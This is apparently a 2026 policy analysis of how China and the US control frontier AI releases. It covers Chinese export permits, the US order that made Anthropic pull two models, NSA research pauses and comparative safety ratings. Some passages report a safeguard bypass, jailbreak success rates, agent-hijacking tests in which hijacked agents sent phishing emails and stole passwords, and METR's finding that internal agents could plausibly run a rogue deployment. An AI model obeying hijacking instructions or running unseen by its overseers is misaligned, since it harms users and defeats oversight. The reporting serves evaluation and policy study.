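For open releases, the ministry promises permits that are "basically" immediate once a company reports the export. If officials approve every application within a day, the system would work as a notice requirement, and developers would only have to file a form and wait briefly. Even then, the draft would tell the commerce ministry which restricted model was about to be released, and when. The state can't count on that notice now, because China's chatbot registration covers services for the mainland public, and a laboratory could publish weights for foreign users without first telling the CAC.

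Advance notice matters more for open weights than for most products because an order to withdraw them after release would come too late. An official who learned of a planned release could ask the company to wait until officials had examined the model's hacking abilities, and might never have to refuse the permit. Outsiders would see only a postponed launch, which they could easily mistake for a routine technical delay.

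Even if permits are nearly automatic, officials could later make them harder to get, for one model or for all of them, and developers would already be used to applying. Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing is allowing the outflow while making clear that it can stop it. The credibility of this threat depends on whether the state would accept losing foreign users, and its behaviour over the H200 suggests that it sometimes retreats when its own companies suffer.

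The best test of the permit would be a strong model that officials had reason to fear. If a Chinese laboratory built an open model as good at hacking as Mythos and published it on schedule, the permit would look like a formality. If a laboratory that had published all its earlier models published only a weaker version and offered the full one only as an online service, that would suggest officials can block a release. Even then, the laboratory might have held the full model back for profit, as Western companies do.

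### The first registrations

Yuyuan Tantian's post, published six days after the announcement, also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". According to Stan, neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, and The Next Web had not verified the post.

The post's wording goes further than the announcement, which requires companies to register but does not mention any rights they gain from doing so. Either "rights" was loose wording, or officials were already treating registration as permission. The difference would matter to a company that registered and then heard nothing. Under the published text, it could presumably go ahead, but a cautious executive who had read the post might wait for confirmation.

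The clearance changed little in practice for the two companies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, notes that people around the world were already using DeepSeek's models. The success of the first known applicants is also unsurprising, because the post was meant to reassure the industry that business could continue as usual. A state-linked account would have had little reason to publicise a refusal or a long delay.

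MiniMax still has a foreign parent company, so officials evidently did not make a Chinese holding structure a condition of registration. DeepSeek registered with the commerce ministry only a month after reports that the CAC was investigating it. Officials could have delayed the registration to punish DeepSeek, but they did not. The CAC may have finished investigating by then, or the two agencies may have handled the matters separately.

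The comment period ended on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the three tests remain proposals and the registration duty continues. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final version that July. At the same pace, the ministries would finish this one in about April 2027, and Chinese developers would have to work under the temporary rule until then.

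## American orders to withhold or delay models, 2026

The US government acted on its own fears about AI hacking four months before China published its draft catalogue. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to take two models off the market, and by the end of the month OpenAI was limiting a release at the government's request.

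### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework that developers could join if they wished. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes how it should work:

- A developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, decides where the threshold lies, using a classified test of hacking ability.
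- The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
- The government helps to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days cover the time before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. A rejected draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

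Trump had been due to sign an earlier version in May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Under a clause in the signed order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing them. But the clause limits only that section, and the Commerce Department kept all its powers under other laws.

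### Ninety minutes to comply

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a weaker version of Mythos 5, with safeguards against use for hacking. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer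 suing over the order.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from American users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The legal ground in Lutnick's letter was a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, but he did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, largely by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Amazon and other companies had given the warnings, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

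Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. A trick that exposes minor flaws could be an early sign that the safeguards would fail on harder tasks, which would matter more for Fable than for a weaker model. But officials published no evidence that the trick had defeated the safeguards on harder tasks. If they had approved the release a few days earlier, either they learned something new from the warnings or they had missed the problem in the first review.

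The episode is much stronger evidence of state control than the software fixes that followed government tests. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but still withdrew a finished product from the market within hours. The order also barred the company's foreign employees from using models that they may have helped to build. Such an order would have been far less effective against an open-weight model.

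### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It had never used one to restrict all foreigners' access to an AI model.

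Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing such a risk. But the second provision names particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement also covered Canadian and British users.

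It is also doubtful whether a chatbot user receives an export, since the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

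The "deemed export" rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only if someone releases the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule under which potential access alone doesn't count as a release.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access lets foreign laboratories distil a model, a danger Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned about. The essay responds by comparing models with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation would not make every output a release of the model.

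No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a future challenger would have to show that Commerce had gone beyond the Act or violated the Constitution.

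### Eighteen days offline

On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, all American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, he credited Anthropic with promising to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

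Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and deal with security problems, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). Neither side published the full commitments. Spencer Fane also found no stated criteria for when Commerce might impose the controls again, so a company can't tell how to avoid them.

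The Commerce Department did not formally consult other agencies before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports. Skipping the review probably helped the department act quickly. It also meant that nobody outside the department had to agree that the danger justified withdrawing the models.

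Anthropic said that Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could presumably switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, but businesses that had built products on Fable had a harder time. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion, which had used Fable for only three days, told the court that every further day without it was eroding the company's ability to survive. A company that wants a judge to act quickly has reason to describe its losses in strong terms. Axios reported that the withdrawal had also weakened allied countries' cyber defences.

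There appears to be no public estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue. The more lasting damage may be to trust in American models. A German bank, for example, now knows that the US government can cut off its AI supplier in an evening, for a reason the bank may never learn. The bank therefore has a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, possibly a Chinese one.

### OpenAI waits too

OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to the government before releasing them. On 26 June it confirmed that, at the government's request, it would at first release them only to a small group of vetted organisations. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, the company objected to making such vetting standard in the long term, but thought cooperating was the best way to release the models more widely in the following weeks.

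There was no published order this time. OpenAI gave up some early sales of a finished model, so its compliance is better evidence than a pledge, though a delay of weeks costs far less than a cancellation. Commerce had shut down a rival's product two weeks earlier, and OpenAI may have complied because a refusal could have brought a similar letter.

### Licensing in all but name?

The administration denies having a licensing system, which would require companies to get permission before acting. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, a law firm, the White House said it was not conducting AI model oversight, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Legally, the order of 2 June supports this account, since releasing a model without asking permission does not violate it.

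Several analysts think companies need permission anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted in early June that the order would amount to compulsory approval, and later cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argues that the delay to GPT-5.6 showed Anthropic was not a special case. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October Lawfare article, also calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

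Their case became stronger in December, when Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei found that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he doesn't name the models or his sources, so outsiders can't check how many releases the government stopped or whether the companies had wanted to go ahead.

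If VandeHei is right, the government's denial is accurate about the text of the order but misleading about how developers get to release a strong model. The best test would be for a developer to release a model above the NSA's threshold without consulting anyone. If nothing happened, the scheme would be voluntary in practice. A developer is unlikely to try this while Commerce can send another letter.

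Secrecy makes the scheme harder to judge. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI's tests of American models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

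There are good reasons to keep some of it secret, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might reveal what the NSA considers dangerous. Those reasons don't apply to deadlines, the kinds of model covered or a way to appeal. China has published the subjects and pass marks of its chatbot tests, so in this respect a Chinese developer knows more about what its government requires than an American one.

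### The Pentagon's contract

The administration had put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic earlier in the year. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

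On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to the department's terms. Officials threatened to end the contract, to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on those terms. The last two threats were hard to reconcile, since declaring the company a risk implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces, while compelling it to supply Claude implied that the model was essential to them.

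Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a label designed mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's instruction, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained barred from Defense Department contracts, but other agencies could use Claude.

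Anthropic kept its exceptions despite the threats and lost the contract as a result. In February its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the contract's $200 million would have been about 1.4% of a year's revenue even if the department had spent it all in one year. The designation was more dangerous, because Hegseth at first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have included Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power.

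Procurement thus gave the government less control than the export order did. Anthropic could turn down a customer and keep its product on sale, and it quickly found a judge willing to examine the government's motives. Under the export order in June, it had to choose between withdrawing two models and risking prosecution.

### Was Anthropic a political target?

The February dispute made many people suspicious of the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened officials and describes the shutdown as another attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws supports this view, since nobody reported an order against GPT-5.5.

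The delay to GPT-5.6 is the best evidence against this view. OpenAI had much better relations with the administration but also had to hold back a model because of concerns about hacking. Amazon's warnings are further evidence, since Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and had little reason to invent a problem that would cost the company money.

Officials may have had a real security concern and still treated Anthropic more harshly because of the earlier quarrel. They sent OpenAI a request before it released its model, but sent Anthropic a legal order, with threats of prosecution, after it had released Fable. Timing could also explain the difference, because a quiet request to delay Fable would have come too late.

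Asked in September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Lutnick said the administration trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). He may have meant security measures, but his explanation offered little reassurance. If officials can keep secret both the reason for an order and the terms for lifting it, outsiders can't tell whether a company made its model safer or just repaired its relations with the government.

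### Shares in steel and chips

The Trump administration has also taken shareholdings in companies, which American governments had rarely done outside financial crises. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government received a golden share for free. The share lets the president appoint a director and veto moving the headquarters, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early.

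The government threatened to use this veto within months. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that US Steel had planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it, and the company reversed its decision. No comparable case is publicly known for the golden shares in ByteDance or Alibaba, but that may be because American companies leak more.

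In August 2025 the government also took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Congress had already approved. The stake came with no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, but the executive kept his job. The stake was more than thirty times as large as the Chinese state fund's 0.28% of DeepSeek, but it carried fewer formal rights than a single golden share in a steel company.

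Neither company develops frontier models, so these cases show only what government equity could do. A golden share in an AI laboratory might let a president veto a model release or the opening of an office abroad, if its terms included that power. The government can already stop a release with an export-control letter, without owning a stake in the developer.

### The NSA asks for a pause

Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

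OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

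All three companies seem to have paused anyway. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported on 7 December, in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that all three had stopped cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. A day earlier, VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether every company complied. Compliance by OpenAI and Anthropic is better established than Google's, because The Information and The New York Times had already reported pauses at those two companies.

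If the reports are right, an unpublished request stopped research at three of the world's leading developers. Like the informal orders to Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, the request had no public text, and outsiders heard about it months later from unnamed people. However, the companies gave up fairly little by complying. They don't sell attacks on encryption, and a laboratory that broke a widely used code might face lawsuits and public anger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about such research. The request would have been a harder test of the companies' obedience if it had covered work they expected to profit from.

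The NSA had also shown the companies stricter rules it was considering. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and developers would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and largely failed.

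A pause also creates a security risk, because flawed encryption stays in use when nobody looks for its weaknesses, and defenders get less warning if a foreign laboratory finds them. In this case, the companies had already found enough for the NSA to tell everyone to move to newer encryption, and both said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

### Proposals in Congress

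By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status |
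|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for unintended actions of their models against other people; lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

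The MONITOR Act would openly create the licence that the June order says it does not create. If developers already wait for the NSA's consent, the Act might change less for them than it seems to, but they would be able to read the rules. Anthropic might support some version of this, since it argued in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set by statute and based on technical facts.

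The SAFE AI Act reaches further into a laboratory than the other two. Evaluators working inside a company could see a model while only its staff are using it, a stage that a test before release can miss. The liability rule seems to fit cases like the Hugging Face hack. The letter to Anthropic took effect in an evening, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028.

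A statute would be slower than a letter but harder for the next president to cancel than Biden's reporting duty, which Trump ended on his first day in office. Its effect on the risk of political use would depend on details such as whether officials must publish their reasons and whether a developer can appeal to a court. All three proposals would place the regulator in the department whose secretary signed the letters to Anthropic, so without such safeguards a new law could give the same officials firmer legal grounds for an equally abrupt decision.

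## What outside tests and ratings find in Chinese and Western labs, 2025 and 2026

A company can obey its government and still be careless with a dangerous model if the government's demands are mostly about other things. Since 2025 several organisations have graded or tested Chinese and Western developers by the same standards. In the broadest comparison, the Chinese companies do much worse than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but about as well as the other Western companies.

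### Seven experts grade nine companies

That comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their letter grades. A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C, and anything below 0.7 is a fail. The index lists Zhipu as Z.ai.

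| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
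| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the six Western ones average 1.54. Nearly all of that difference comes from the top three Western companies, since the other three, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average only 0.77.

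The gap between the leaders and the Chinese companies is clearest in risk assessment, which all the Chinese companies failed because they had published almost nothing to assess. They did better on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy and a company's record of incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba scored above both Meta and xAI there. Chinese law regulates some of these matters, including labels on AI-generated content, which may explain the better scores, although DeepSeek faces the same laws and got a D-.

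Six of the seven experts work in North America or Britain. The seventh, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether he graded the Chinese companies differently than the other six did.

The standard may also favour Western companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it scored self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese firms have less need for self-governance because China already regulates AI. In 2026 the institute gave the expert panel a summary of Chinese law to help it allow for this. The panel still called it "complete passivity" to leave extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

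Missing evidence can lower a grade too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey. Zhipu answered it but scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba.

### Who publishes a framework and admits testers

The institute's evidence also shows which companies follow three important practices. The table adds xAI's agreement with CAISI and a later test by Zhipu. "Dangerous abilities" here means skills such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

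| Company | Public framework for severe risks | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, including UK AISI |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, including UK AISI and CAISI |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, with large gaps | Agreement with CAISI since May 2026 |
| Zhipu | No | No details | Security partners, before it published GLM-5.3's weights |
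| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | None reported |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None reported |
| Mistral | No | No | None reported |

All five American-owned companies publish a framework and test results. The other four, which include the French company Mistral as well as the Chinese companies, publish neither. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies send a framework to the AI Office, so it may have one that isn't public. Such documents also differ greatly, which the count doesn't show. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks focus on risks in particular fields as well as on catastrophes.

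The leading US companies published frameworks to protect their reputations and keep their promises, before California's SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for large developers. For each new frontier model, these developers must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part, but the law doesn't require them to let outsiders take part. Outside testing is therefore still mostly voluntary, although since June 2026 companies have had reason to fear an export-control order if they refuse it.

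The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly deals with frontier risks. Official guidance recommends regular tests for loss of control. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the possible dangers, but its detailed testing requirement concerns cyberattacks.

Companies that let outsiders examine their models also risk more embarrassing findings. The testing organisation METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR had no chance to look for the same problem at Chinese companies, so its report doesn't show that they are free of it.

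Outside testers don't always get access in time, either. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing one model only after its own staff had used it widely for a while. The index's reviewers also questioned whether testers paid by OpenAI and Google DeepMind are independent.

### The American government tests Chinese models

CAISI doesn't need a Chinese company's permission to test an open-weight model, because it can download the weights. The table summarises five of its evaluations. UK AISI took part in the last one.

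| Model | Tested | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Much weaker than American models' |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 40% on a hacking benchmark, against 74% for GPT-5 | No results published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | No results published |
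| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well below the best American models at hacking | Did not stop hacking tasks |

In its first evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

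CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the agency also publishes findings that favour Chinese companies. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The same evaluation shows why a company's own results need checking. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests found it level with one released eight months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to get a particular outcome. But some of the tests are private, so DeepSeek can't repeat them.

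CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) makes it hard to generalise from DeepSeek to other Chinese laboratories. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software and had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

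These comparisons put the Chinese model at a disadvantage, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters that Zhipu's online service might add, but tested the Claude and GPT models as the public receives them, with the companies' separate filters. Testing GLM-5.2 this way is a fair measure of what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but not of how well Zhipu protects the users of its own app. DeepSeek drew a similar distinction in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, where it rated the model's own safety as moderate and said that the company's risk-control system made the complete service much safer.

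The joint test of Kimi K3 mainly measured the model's ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On another test, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

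Weak safeguards do less harm on a less capable model, so the Chinese laboratories' lag has probably limited the danger. That protection is shrinking, at least for hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models and found a smaller gap in hacking ability than before.

### Tests from Beijing and from private companies

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, has run its own comparison since 2025, starting with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only 40% of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards, while 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80.

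A Chinese organisation put the same two developers at the top, which is evidence against the suspicion that Western raters simply favour Western companies. Google's models also failed to stay above 80, so the result doesn't show that Western laboratories are better in general. Honesty was a wider problem, with only four models scoring above 80 and 30% scoring below 50 on a benchmark that checks whether a model lies.

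In its report for early 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its May *AI Safety in China* newsletter. Chinese and American rules may both contribute to this pattern, because neither government requires companies to meet a set standard for keeping control of their models. The pattern could also arise without regulation, since customers notice a chatbot that helps criminals sooner than one that might someday evade its developer's control.

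The strength of safeguards varies widely between American companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested four American models in July 2026 and estimated the cost of bypassing their safeguards. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. All four companies face much the same federal and Californian law, so the law can't explain the difference.

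A newer test of how leading models behave as agents found large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

### Zhipu delays its weights

In August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes the company's explanation that an open world "must also have an open shield". Zhipu evaluated the model with vetted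 security partners during the delay, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and then published the weights.

No published Chinese rule required this. Zhipu may have wanted to protect its reputation, since CAISI had reported a month earlier that GLM-5.2 would help to build attacks. Officials may also have made an informal request, because the commerce ministry had been talking with Zhipu that summer about limiting foreign access to advanced models. Either way, the two weeks did the company little harm. The safeguards it added won't stop attackers who remove them, which anyone with the weights can do by retraining the model to stop refusing.

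### Money and open release

Chinese laboratories may do less safety work partly because they have less money. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. Testing for biological risks can require specialists, and a company that is short of computing power may prefer to use it for training. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba is rich and scored no better than Zhipu, while xAI scored worse than both.

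Open release probably explains more of the difference in safeguards than nationality or government rules do. Whatever its country, a company can watch for misuse, block users and update its filters every day only if it keeps its weights private. Most of the Chinese models in these tests are open and most of the American ones are closed, so a simple comparison between countries doesn't separate the effect of open release from the effect of country.

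Testers could separate the effect of open release from other causes by downloading open models of similar ability from both countries and running them without filters. CAISI's first evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the published summary combines the American models into one jailbreak figure. If jailbreaks worked about as often on American open models as on Chinese ones, open release would be the more likely cause. If they worked much less often on the American models, the difference would have to come from something else, such as the companies' priorities, resources or government demands.
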